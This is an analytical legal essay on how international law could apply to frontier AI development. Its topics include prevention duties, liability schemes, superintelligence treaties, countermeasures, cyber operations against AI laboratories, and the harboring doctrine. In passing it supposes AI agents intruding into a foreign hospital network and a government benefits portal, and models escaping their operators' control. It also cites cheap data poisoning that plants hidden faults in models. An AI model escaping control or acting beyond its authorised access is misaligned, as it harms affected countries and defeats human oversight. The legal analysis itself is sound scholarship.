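A system lighter than licensing might satisfy customary law. Companies could notify the government of training runs above a certain amount of compute, and officials could keep the power to intervene. The courts have asked for adequate laws, procedures and enforcement, and for vigilance in applying them, but they have not specifically required licences. A notification rule would be inadequate if nobody enforced it.

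The state must base its decision to authorise a project on an assessment of the harm it could cause abroad. For a frontier model, this would mean testing whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons, how it behaves when it has tools and little supervision, and how well the company protects it from theft. The state would not have to run the tests itself, but it would need people able to judge them. The Pulp Mills judgment suggests that the state would have considerable freedom to choose the method of assessment, but would have to make one.

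The duty to notify other states is harder to adapt to AI. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) require the host to send its risk assessment to the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to allow the activity. Uruguay knew that the mill's waste would flow past Argentina, whereas a general-purpose model could affect almost any country. Few governments would delay a major release for six months while nearly 200 others considered it, or share the technical details so widely. Article 14 allows the host to withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can.

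Article 11 is more practical because it lets the worried state start the process. If that state has reasonable grounds for concern, it can send the host a documented explanation and ask to be notified. If the host refuses, it must give reasons, and the two must consult if the worried state is not satisfied. During the consultations the host must, on request, introduce feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. If the talks fail, the host may go ahead, but it must take the worried state's interests into account. A state can also demand a fact-finding commission if a dispute is still unresolved after six months. The commission's findings would not be binding, but they could be valuable when a company holds most of the evidence.

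The duty to warn in an emergency has the firmest basis, since Albania's failure to warn the British ships was central to its responsibility. Under Article 17, the host must notify affected states without delay and pass on what it knows. If American officials learned that an AI agent from an American company was loose in a foreign hospital network, they would have strong legal and political reasons to tell that country's government immediately. Officials can give this warning only if the company tells them, so mandatory incident reporting is probably the most useful measure a host could adopt. It is also relatively inexpensive and does not require agreement on how dangerous AI will become.

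### Compensation when prevention fails

A victim may receive nothing even if the host state broke its duty. CMS's *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change*, another law firm's summary, notes that full reparation requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the injury. In 2007, the Court ordered no compensation to Bosnia for Serbia's failure to try to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because nobody had shown that a proper effort would have averted it. A state harmed by an AI system would have to show that an inspection or a licence condition would have stopped the harm. If the host had done everything reasonable, it would owe nothing, however large the loss.

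Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI governance has concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens after harm occurs. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, they may be able to sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is responsible. Tran looks for ways to deal with such cases in vaccine injury schemes, financial crises, nuclear power and environmental law. The resulting principles are strict liability (which does not depend on fault), channelling claims to one party, and common funds that spread the cost.

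Tran matches remedies to risks according to how complex the harm is and how urgently it needs a response. Private insurance suits small losses with identifiable victims, and some insurers are already testing cover for chatbot errors. Accidents on the scale of a nuclear disaster may need the state as insurer of last resort. A sudden systemic crisis, such as a failure of critical infrastructure across several countries, requires emergency cooperation between governments. Slow and diffuse harms are the hardest to compensate. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that may not produce a public good as vaccination does.

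Nuclear law has the most developed version of these ideas. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault, and victims do not have to work out which supplier was to blame. The operator must carry insurance, and its liability can be capped. An AI version could direct all claims to the developer, even when a cloud provider or customer contributed to the harm. But such a system protects only people in countries that join it. The Soviet Union was not a party to either convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to victims abroad.

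Space law goes further and makes the state itself pay. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if a private company launched them. The claimant need not prove attribution or a lack of diligence. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. The convention is the closest existing model for holding a state responsible for a private AI project, but it would be difficult to apply to AI. Launches are few and easy to trace, whereas anyone can copy an openly released model and run it in another country. States also accepted the convention when governments carried out nearly all launches, while a similar rule for AI would make the United States and China liable for some of their most valuable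 private companies.

Tran sees rivalry between states as a major obstacle to any global scheme and does not propose a specific institution. Host states could take a smaller step by requiring developers to insure against harm abroad and by letting foreign victims sue in their courts on the same terms as residents. Article 15 of the Commission's prevention articles already calls for that equal access.

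## Would building a dangerous AI system itself break international law?

A government that fears a foreign training run would rather stop it than be compensated for the damage afterwards, and its case would be much stronger if the run itself were unlawful. In late 2026 it was not, because no treaty in force forbade training an advanced AI model. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, also held in the Lotus case of 1927 that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. An objecting government therefore has to show that the run breaks some more general rule.

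### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 left this gap open. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would start regular talks, with a meeting due by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims, none of which limits what a company may build: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

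According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement recorded this. An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to its foreign minister's oral assurance about Greenland. But the understanding between Trump and Xi concerns military decisions, so it doesn't limit which models a company can train.

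UN bodies have discussed the narrower question of autonomous weapons since 2013, but even these talks have produced no binding rule. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

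Customary law offers no substitute, because it requires a general practice that states accept as law, and Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### Preparation and breach

The duty to prevent harm to other countries is hard to use as the basis for a claim before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. Roberto Ago, who was drafting the articles in 1978, had proposed the same rule more bluntly, saying there was no breach unless the state failed to prevent the event and it then happened.

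In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide is actually committed (*Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007). The duty to act begins earlier, when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but a state that ignores the risk does not breach the duty unless genocide follows. By the same reasoning, a host state that let a reckless company train a model capable of shutting down foreign power grids would not breach its duty to prevent that harm until the model shut one down.

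The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and said it was not laying down a rule for every duty of prevention. A claimant could therefore argue that the holding does not extend to AI. That argument would be hard to make, because the Court relied on Article 14(3), which covers duties of prevention generally.

The law also distinguishes a wrongful act from preparations for it. In the 1970s Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned the work, and Czechoslovakia built a replacement on its own territory that would divert most of the river. In 1997 the Court held that Czechoslovakia had not acted wrongfully by building this, because it could still have abandoned the works, but that it committed a breach when it dammed the river in October 1992. The International Law Commission (2007), in its commentary on Article 14, adopts the Court's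 test that preparation is not a breach if it does not "predetermine the final decision to be taken".

Most training runs pass this test easily, since the company can stop the run, delete the model or keep it in the laboratory. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is different because nobody can recall them afterwards. A run is also different if the system might escape its operators' control before anyone decides to release it. In those cases an objecting government could plausibly argue that the preparation and the dangerous act are the same. The Commission offers no formula for drawing the line, which it says depends on the facts and the content of the rule in question.

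### Failing to regulate

A better argument relies on duties to take specific steps. A state breaches such a duty by not taking those steps, whatever the result.

The best precedent concerns a road that Costa Rica built along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken general international law by failing to assess the road's environmental impact beforehand. It dismissed Nicaragua's claim that Costa Rica had also breached its duty to prevent harm, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The ruling goes further than the Pulp Mills judgment, where the procedural duties that Uruguay broke came from a river treaty. Judge Joan Donoghue went further still, writing that a state that plans a project carelessly can be responsible even if its neighbour suffers no material damage.

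It is uncertain whether the same duty applies to AI, because the cases concern the physical environment. If it does, a host state that had no means of checking its laboratories' projects would be in breach as soon as a dangerous project began. The Court's 2025 climate opinion also suggests this, because it treated a state's failure to meet its obligations as the wrongful act, not the emissions themselves.

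This argument makes the host state's failure to carry out an assessment unlawful, but not the training run itself. The state could remedy that failure by doing the assessment and then allow the company to continue. A foreign government that wanted the run to stop would have gained information and some delay.

### Threats and precaution

The UN Charter bans threatening force as well as using it, so a government that builds a powerful AI system might breach the Charter before using the system. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if using that force would be unlawful. It declined to say that possessing nuclear weapons as a deterrent is always a threat.

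Building an AI system is less clearly a threat than pointing a missile at another state. Making a specific demand is more clearly one. In 2000 Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig working under a licence from Guyana to leave disputed waters or face the consequences, and in 2007 an arbitral tribunal ruled that this was a threat of force. A government that told its neighbour to give up a province or lose its air defences to an AI system would be making a similar threat. A company's boasts about its model would not count, because the threat has to come from the state.

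The precautionary principle does not close the gap either. In the Pulp Mills case the Court held that the principle did not reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina still had to prove its case. A government complaining about a laboratory would have to do the same, usually with far less evidence than Argentina could collect from the river.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for the claim that general principles outlaw dangerous technology. In Nicaragua's 1986 case against the United States, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. In 1996 the Court found, by eleven votes to three, that neither custom nor treaty contained a comprehensive and universal prohibition. It also concluded,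 on the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that using the weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but that it could not say whether their use would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

Most limits on nuclear weapons came from specific treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned its parties from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them, and requires those states to accept inspections of their nuclear material. The International Court of Justice saw such treaties as signs of a possible future ban, not as a ban in themselves. If general international law did not prohibit using weapons that can destroy a city, it is unlikely to prohibit training software that also has many peaceful uses.

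Existing arms treaties may still cover a few AI projects. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires its parties to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory. In 2004 the UN Security Council, in resolution 1540, ordered every state to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by private actors. Both would probably cover a laboratory that trained a model to design a pathogen for terrorists. They would not cover a company that built a general-purpose model with the same ability, because it did not build the model for that purpose.

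### What a treaty on superintelligence would change

Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban it instead of waiting for another warning shot. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports building it. In September 2026 world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. The institute's Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls in *Statement* but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

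A national ban would stop companies, but the state could still repeal it. A government can bind itself under international law by making a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its president's statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, although no other state had offered anything in return. The promise has to show that the government intends to be bound, and governments have generally been careful not to show that intention when talking about AI.

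For its members, a treaty would remove most of the difficulties described so far. If it followed the Biological Weapons Convention, each party would have to prohibit certain training runs and prevent anyone on its territory from carrying them out. The company's conduct would not need to be attributed to the state, because the state would be answering for its own failure. The treaty's wording would determine when a state was in breach. A state would breach a duty to prohibit if it passed no law in time, and a duty to prevent once a run took place that reasonable efforts would have stopped. Because the run itself would be the event to be prevented under Article 14(3), other members could claim a breach without waiting for damage.

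States that did not join would have no obligations under the treaty, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members, and the United States, Britain and France had already said they would never join. A superintelligence treaty without the United States or China would not cover most frontier developers. Its rules might become customary law in time, but only if the states most affected also followed them.

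The Security Council could bind all states, as it did in resolution 1540, though the United States and China can each veto any resolution. States that join an agreement could also put lawful pressure on those that don't. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil require pre-deployment testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. Over 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, but states have not yet agreed on red lines.

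Even willing states would find it difficult to define the banned act. A ban on "superintelligence" would prohibit a result that nobody can be sure a project will produce until it has. A ban on systems with particular abilities, such as improving themselves without human help, has the same problem, since developers usually discover what a model can do by testing it after training. Capping the computing power used in training would be safer because the limit applies earlier, but better methods let developers get more from the same computing power. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, university researchers took only months to add similar abilities to existing models, for a few thousand dollars or less. A cap that was strict when the treaty was signed could be useless three years later, so the treaty would need a body with the power to lower it.

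A treaty could also judge AI projects by their purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, which lets laboratories keep small samples for vaccine research. This test works less well for AI because a company aiming at superintelligence can truthfully say that it wants to cure diseases. The most workable treaty would probably combine a compute limit with controls on large clusters of chips, even though this would also forbid some harmless projects.

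### Who may complain, and what they can demand

If a state breaches a future treaty or the duty to assess a project, Article 30 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires it to stop any wrongful act that is still going on. It must also promise not to repeat the act, where circumstances require. Article 31 requires full reparation for any injury. The state must restore the earlier situation or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

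A state that breaks international law without causing harm usually owes no compensation. The injured state can seek satisfaction, which may be an apology or a court's declaration that the other state broke the law. Bosnia received only a declaration for Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. If a model was trained in breach of a treaty, restoring the earlier situation might mean deleting the model, which would be pointless if copies had already spread.

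A state's right to demand an end to a breach lasts only as long as the obligation. After French agents blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to confine two of them to a Pacific island for three years but brought them home early. In 1990 a tribunal found that France had breached the agreement, but it would not order their return because the three years had passed. A state that broke a one-year moratorium on training might likewise escape an order to stop if the moratorium expired before the dispute was settled.

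Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if the breached obligation was owed to it individually. If the obligation was owed to a group, a member counts as injured if the breach especially affects it, or if the breach radically changes the position of every member except the one in breach. The Commission's example of an obligation of this last kind is a disarmament treaty, where each party gives up weapons only because the rest do. A ban on superintelligence would fit well, so a single cheating member would injure all the others.

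Article 48 allows states that are not injured to complain about breaches of obligations that protect a collective interest. They can demand an end to the breach and reparation for the victims, but not compensation for themselves. The Gambia used this kind of standing in 2019 to sue Myanmar at the International Court of Justice over the treatment of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, and in 2022 the Court let the case proceed. Finding a court with jurisdiction is harder than having standing, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986 and China has none in force. A claim against either would need that state's consent or a treaty that sends the dispute to the Court.

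### Countermeasures

An injured state can also act on its own. Under Articles 22 and 49, it may stop performing some of its obligations towards the wrongdoing state to make that state comply, but not to punish it. For example, it might suspend tariff concessions or stop honouring an agreement on landing rights. It should choose steps that it can reverse where possible, and must end them when the other state complies.

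A state can take countermeasures only in response to a breach that has already happened, not one it expects. If it is mistaken about the breach, its countermeasures are themselves unlawful. Such a mistake is a serious risk with AI, where the evidence may consist of satellite pictures of a data centre and a guess about what is running inside.

Article 50 also rules out countermeasures that involve force, threats of force or violations of fundamental human rights. Article 52 requires the injured state first to demand compliance, announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Under Article 51, the measure must be commensurate with the injury. The Court held that Czechoslovakia failed this test when it responded to Hungary's breach by depriving Hungary of its fair share of the Danube. Shutting down a country's hospitals to stop one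 training run would be more clearly disproportionate.

The measure must also target the responsible state. If the host country is in breach, an operation against a company's computers there might qualify, with the company's losses as a side effect. If some of the computers are in a third country that has done nothing wrong, the operation may violate that country's rights without a legal excuse.

Lawyers disagree on whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission left the question open in Article 54 of its articles on state responsibility, which preserves their right to take "lawful measures" without saying which measures are lawful. Many countries froze the Russian central bank's assets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some lawyers defend this as a third-state countermeasure. In 2019, Estonia said that states may help an injured state with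 countermeasures against cyberattacks, and France rejected the idea. The answer matters to small countries because a tariff imposed by one of them alone would have little effect on the United States or China.

### When is a cyber intrusion itself unlawful?

A state needs to justify an action as a countermeasure only if the action would otherwise break international law. Whether a cyber operation against a foreign laboratory would do so depends on an unsettled question about sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments into three camps on that question.

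France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state violates the other state's sovereignty, even if it causes no damage. Most Western governments, Japan and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* require an effect, such as physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace and relies on the ban on intervention, which covers only coercion. Kurosaki groups the United States with Britain because the US government says that operations may be unlawful "in certain circumstances" but does not commit itself to a sovereignty rule.

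The practical differences are large, as the likely results for three operations against an AI laboratory show:

| Position | Copying model weights | Corrupting training data | Disabling the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access (France, African Union) | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Certain effects (*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Japan) | Probably no breach | Disputed | Breach |
| Coercion only (Britain) | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Breach only if it coerces the government |

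The middle column is disputed because poisoned data can give a model a hidden fault that may not show up for months, if ever. Poisoning data is also cheap. Kurosaki cites research in which an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for 60 dollars.

The same positions affect complaints about AI agents. If American officials had ordered the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, the entry alone would have been a breach on the African Union's view. On the *Tallinn Manual* view, Australia would have had to show something more, such as disruption to benefit payments. Britain's view would require coercion, and collecting statistics is not coercive. Since the agent belonged to a private company, these thresholds matter indirectly, by helping to determine whether it did anything contrary to Australia's rights and so whether the United States had a duty to stop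 it.

Kurosaki's paradox is that the governments with the most freedom to break into foreign laboratories have the least legal protection for their own. If a foreign intelligence service copied an American company's weights, Washington would have no clear basis for calling the theft unlawful, and therefore none for countermeasures, though it could still use sanctions and criminal charges. He thinks customary law is moving towards the strict rule, partly because governments now treat model weights as national security assets. His evidence shows that governments have a growing motive to adopt that rule, but not that they have adopted it. The United States and Britain, which have carried out many such operations, have not accepted it, and he acknowledges that custom does not form by majority vote.

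### Necessity

If the host state has not committed a prior breach, a government that wants to interfere with a foreign laboratory has one other possible justification, Article 25, which excuses conduct that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The conduct must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. The plea does not require wrongdoing by the other state, which makes it attractive against a lawful project. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall and spilled huge amounts of oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn what was left, and no government protested. The ship's owner had already abandoned it, so the example is of little help in judging whether a state could justify destroying a working laboratory.

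Imminence would be the main obstacle to a plea of necessity. Hungary pleaded necessity to justify stopping work on the Danube dams, citing dangers to drinking water and wildlife. The Court agreed that the environment could be an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain. It added that a distant peril can still be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Some researchers describe the peril from superintelligence as certain and inevitable, but many disagree, and a court would be unlikely to call it certain while they do. The objecting state would also have to show that diplomacy, trade measures and better defences at home could not work.

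Article 25 also bars a state from pleading necessity if it contributed to the situation. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese laboratory to prevent a dangerous race, China could reply that American companies were in the same race with their government's encouragement. A country with no frontier laboratory could plead necessity more convincingly, though it would usually be less able to act against the project.

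## What is the harboring doctrine, and how settled is it?

The harboring doctrine is the claim that a state may treat a government that shelters terrorists as it treats the terrorists themselves, including by using military force against it. The United States pressed this claim after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Countermeasures cannot involve force, so the doctrine depends on the law of self-defence.

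### The position before 2001

The UN Charter bans the use of force, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", without specifying who must commit the attack. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a state's "sending" of armed bands against another state, or its "substantial involvement" in their attacks.

The International Court of Justice relied on that definition in its *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). The Court had to decide whether the United States was defending El Salvador, whose rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. It held that sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if the operation is serious enough, but that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical help is not. Such help may still be unlawful, but it gives the victim no right to go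 to war. Judge Robert Jennings agreed that supplying weapons alone was not an attack, but argued in dissent that it could form part of one when a state was also involved in other ways. If arming a group is not an armed attack, merely letting it live in the country is not one either.

Some governments had already claimed more. *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope, 2018) describes how Israel argued in the 1970s that it could strike armed groups in Lebanon because Lebanon would not or could not stop them. The Security Council denounced the strikes. In 1998, after the terrorist network al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States fired missiles at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan. It told the Council that it had repeatedly asked the authorities in both countries to stop helping al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. In October 1999 the Council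 ordered the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, to surrender him, and imposed sanctions when they did not.

### September and October 2001

On the evening of the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, President George W. Bush promised to make "no distinction between the terrorists who committed these acts and those who harbor them". The promise appears in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2001), the official record of his speeches.

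The next day, the Security Council adopted resolution 1368, in which it recognised the right of self-defence and warned that anyone who had aided or harbored the attackers would be held accountable. It called the attacks a threat to international peace and did not use the term "armed attack", but it would have had little reason to mention self-defence if it had thought it irrelevant.

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September, and Bush signed it four days later. It allows the president to use force against nations, organisations or persons that he determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks or harbored those responsible. The statute treats harboring the same as planning, but it settles only the president's powers under American law, because Congress cannot give the United States a right against another country.

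On 20 September, as Baptist Press reported, Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, close the terrorist camps and open them to American inspection, protect foreign aid workers and release imprisoned foreigners. He said the United States would regard any nation that continued to harbor or support terrorism as "a hostile regime". The Taliban did not comply but made counter-offers. A council of Afghan clerics recommended asking bin Laden to leave voluntarily, and the Taliban's ambassador in Pakistan said they would not surrender him without evidence. The Taliban later offered to try him in Afghanistan and, after the bombing had begun, to discuss sending him to a third country. Bush had said his demands were not open to negotiation, and he rejected these offers.

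American and British forces attacked Afghanistan on 7 October. The same day the American ambassador, John Negroponte, notified the Security Council under Article 51 in the *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2001). He wrote that the Taliban supported al-Qaeda, that their decision to let it use Afghan territory had made the September attacks possible, and that they had refused to change their policy. He did not describe the attacks as the Taliban's own act, but he listed Taliban military installations as well as al-Qaeda camps among the targets.

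Few governments objected. According to the United Nations' *Press Statement on Terrorist Threats by Security Council President* (2001), Council members took note of the American and British letters, and RFE/RL (2001) reported that they had accepted the justification. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time. But Negroponte had added that self-defence might require action against "other organizations and other States", and Dawn quoted Secretary-General Kofi Annan as saying this sentence had caused "some anxiety" among members.

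This reaction is weaker evidence for a general doctrine than it looks. The Taliban had defied binding orders about bin Laden for almost two years, and only three governments had ever recognised them as rulers of Afghanistan. States that accepted the war in those circumstances did not necessarily accept Bush's broader statement about everyone who harbors terrorists.

### What the doctrine claims

People who invoke harboring may be making any of three legal claims, which need different evidence and justify different responses.

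On one view, harboring terrorists makes their attack the host state's own act, so the victim may fight the host's government as well as the terrorists. This view has little support in the general rules of attribution, because sheltering a group is not the same as directing it or adopting its acts. The Taliban's ambassador condemned the September 2001 attacks. Some lawyers argue that the response to those attacks created a looser rule for terrorism. Brunnée and Toope find that states have become more willing to see a government as substantially involved in an attack when it supports the attackers. Merely tolerating the attackers is a weaker basis, and no international court has held that it is enough.

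The claim that harboring breaches the host state's own duty is much less controversial. That duty follows from the Corfu Channel judgment, and in 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states must not acquiesce in organised activity on their territory aimed at committing violent terrorist acts abroad. A breach allows countermeasures but does not by itself permit bombing.

The most disputed claim is that a victim state may use force against an armed group on the host's soil even if the host is neither responsible for the attack nor at fault. For example, a government might try and fail to clear a camp from mountains that its soldiers cannot reach. On this view, a neighbour that the group had attacked could bomb the camp, even though the government had not joined in the attacks and had not necessarily breached a duty. The claim does not cover force against the host's army or government,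 so it could not by itself have justified overthrowing the Taliban, which American and allied forces had largely done by the end of 2001.

### The duty to deny safe haven

Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted on 28 September 2001, made the duty not to harbor terrorists binding on every UN member. States must deny safe haven to people who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, and must prevent such people from using a state's territory against other countries. States must also freeze terrorists' funds, give them no active or passive support, and bring them to justice. The Council set up a committee to monitor compliance and gave governments 90 days to report to it.

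The duty is now among the most settled parts of the subject, though its scope is less clear. The Council did not define terrorism in 2001, so a government can accept the duty and still deny that it covers a particular group. The Council reaffirmed the right of self-defence in the resolution's preamble but did not authorise force against states that fail to comply.

The United States also penalises harboring through its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The secretary of state lists a government after finding that it has repeatedly supported acts of international terrorism. Congress specified in 2004 that such support could include knowingly letting terrorists use the country as a sanctuary. A listed country loses most American aid, cannot buy American weapons, and faces strict controls on importing goods with military uses. The United States put Sudan, where bin Laden lived from 1991 to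 1996, on the list in 1993 and removed it in 2020 after it agreed to pay 335 million dollars to American victims of terrorism.

Most of these penalties are retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), but one, the loss of immunity from lawsuits, is legally doubtful. American victims may sue a listed state in American courts, although international law normally protects governments from being sued abroad and few other countries have a similar exception. Listing depends on foreign policy as well as evidence. The United States never listed Afghanistan under the Taliban, because it did not recognise them as the government, and imposed separate sanctions on the movement.

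### Unwilling or unable

Lawyers call the claim about force on the host's soil the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks 2012) gives the fullest account. Under the doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a group based abroad must first find out whether the host will suppress the threat. If the host is willing and able, force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. If the host is unwilling or unable, the victim may use necessary and proportionate force against the group without the host's consent.

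Deeks treats the test as part of the rule that force in self-defence must be necessary, and traces it to the law of neutrality. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a belligerent could pursue a beaten enemy into a neutral country that let it recover there for a fresh attack. In 1837 British troops crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer carrying supplies and men to Canadian rebels. Britain argued that the Americans were not stopping the rebels, and the United States replied that it was enforcing its neutrality laws. Deeks lists 39 cases over nearly two centuries in which states used force abroad against such groups, or against a third state's forces, without the host's consent.

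She criticises the test for giving governments almost no guidance, and proposes that a victim state should:

- seek the host's consent or cooperation before acting alone;
- weigh how serious and how imminent the threat is;
- ask the host to deal with the group and allow it reasonable time;
- assess fairly how much control the host has over the area, and what its forces can do;
- consider whether the host's own plan would work;
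- take account of past dealings with the host.

The victim could skip the request if it had strong reason to think that the host would warn the group. American officials gave this reason for not telling Pakistan about the raid that killed bin Laden in 2011. Deeks considers a milder rule, under which force would be lawful only if the host had failed to exercise due diligence. She rejects it because a victim could not lawfully defend itself against further attacks if a weak host government had done its best to stop them. This is the best argument for the "unable" half of the doctrine, but it explains only why a victim would want the right to use force, not why the host should lose its protection from force. A critic writing in Just Security objects that supporters don't present the test as a rule of attribution or explain that loss in any other way.

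Deeks acknowledges that she takes most of her factors from what intervening governments said in their own defence, which favours states strong enough to intervene. She also acknowledges finding no case in which a state clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation, so her cases do not by themselves establish a customary rule.

The attacked state also usually decides for itself whether the host has done enough, at least until the Security Council reviews the case. In 2002 Russia told the UN that Georgia was failing to suppress Chechen fighters on its territory, and bombed targets there. The United States criticised the bombing, although it used the same test itself. Deeks's checklist would help other governments ask better questions, but they would still need intelligence to check the answers.

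### Syria and the count of states

The doctrine's main test came in Syria, where an American-led coalition began bombing Islamic State in September 2014. The group had seized large parts of Syria and Iraq. Iraq had asked for help, but Syria had not consented to the strikes. The United States told the Security Council that states must be able to defend themselves when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory. Canada and Australia used similar wording in 2015.

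Other members of the coalition were more cautious. Several Arab states joined the strikes without giving a clear legal argument, and France relied on self-defence in general terms. After Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the UN Security Council passed resolution 2249, which called for "all necessary measures" in territory the group held but did not authorise force in the usual form. Germany and Belgium then argued that they could act without Syria's consent because Syria had lost control of that territory. Their argument would not cover a small cell in a country with a functioning government.

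*Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, an October 2016 survey of 26 states by Deeks and Elena Chachko, counted ten as explicit supporters, three as implicit supporters, nine as ambiguous and four (Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela) as opponents. Brunnée and Toope accept only the United States, Israel, Australia and Turkey as clear supporters, and consider Britain's position ambiguous. Much of the gap comes from how the two pairs read particular documents. The survey counts Germany as a supporter, for instance, while Brunnée and Toope think Germany proposed a narrower rule. They also note that Britain's prime minister used the phrase in public but his government left it out of its letters to the Council.

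The lower count seems closer to the truth as a measure of what states accept as law. In *The Absence of Practice Supporting the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, 2015), Kevin Jon Heller argues that scholars cannot infer a state's support for the test merely from its joining the bombing. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, insisted in 2016 that Article 51 was restrictive and should not be rewritten or reinterpreted. That statement is hard to reconcile with widespread acceptance of the test, though it is not a direct rejection because it did not mention the test.

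Governments do not always act in line with such statements. Pakistan, a member of the Movement, protested against the 2011 raid as an "unauthorized unilateral action". It has since bombed Afghanistan, accusing the restored Taliban government of sheltering Pakistani militants. In March 2026 the Taliban accused Pakistan of killing more than 400 people in one air strike.

### The Court's reserve

The International Court of Justice has twice had the chance to settle whether a state can act in self-defence against a private group. In 2004 it advised that the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank was unlawful. Israel had cited resolutions 1368 and 1373. The Court answered that Article 51 concerns an armed attack by one state against another, and that Israel did not attribute the attacks on it to a foreign state. It added that the resolutions addressed a different situation, because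 the threat to Israel came from territory Israel itself controlled. Judges Rosalyn Higgins, Pieter Kooijmans and Thomas Buergenthal questioned the limit to attacks by states, which has no explicit basis in the wording of Article 51.

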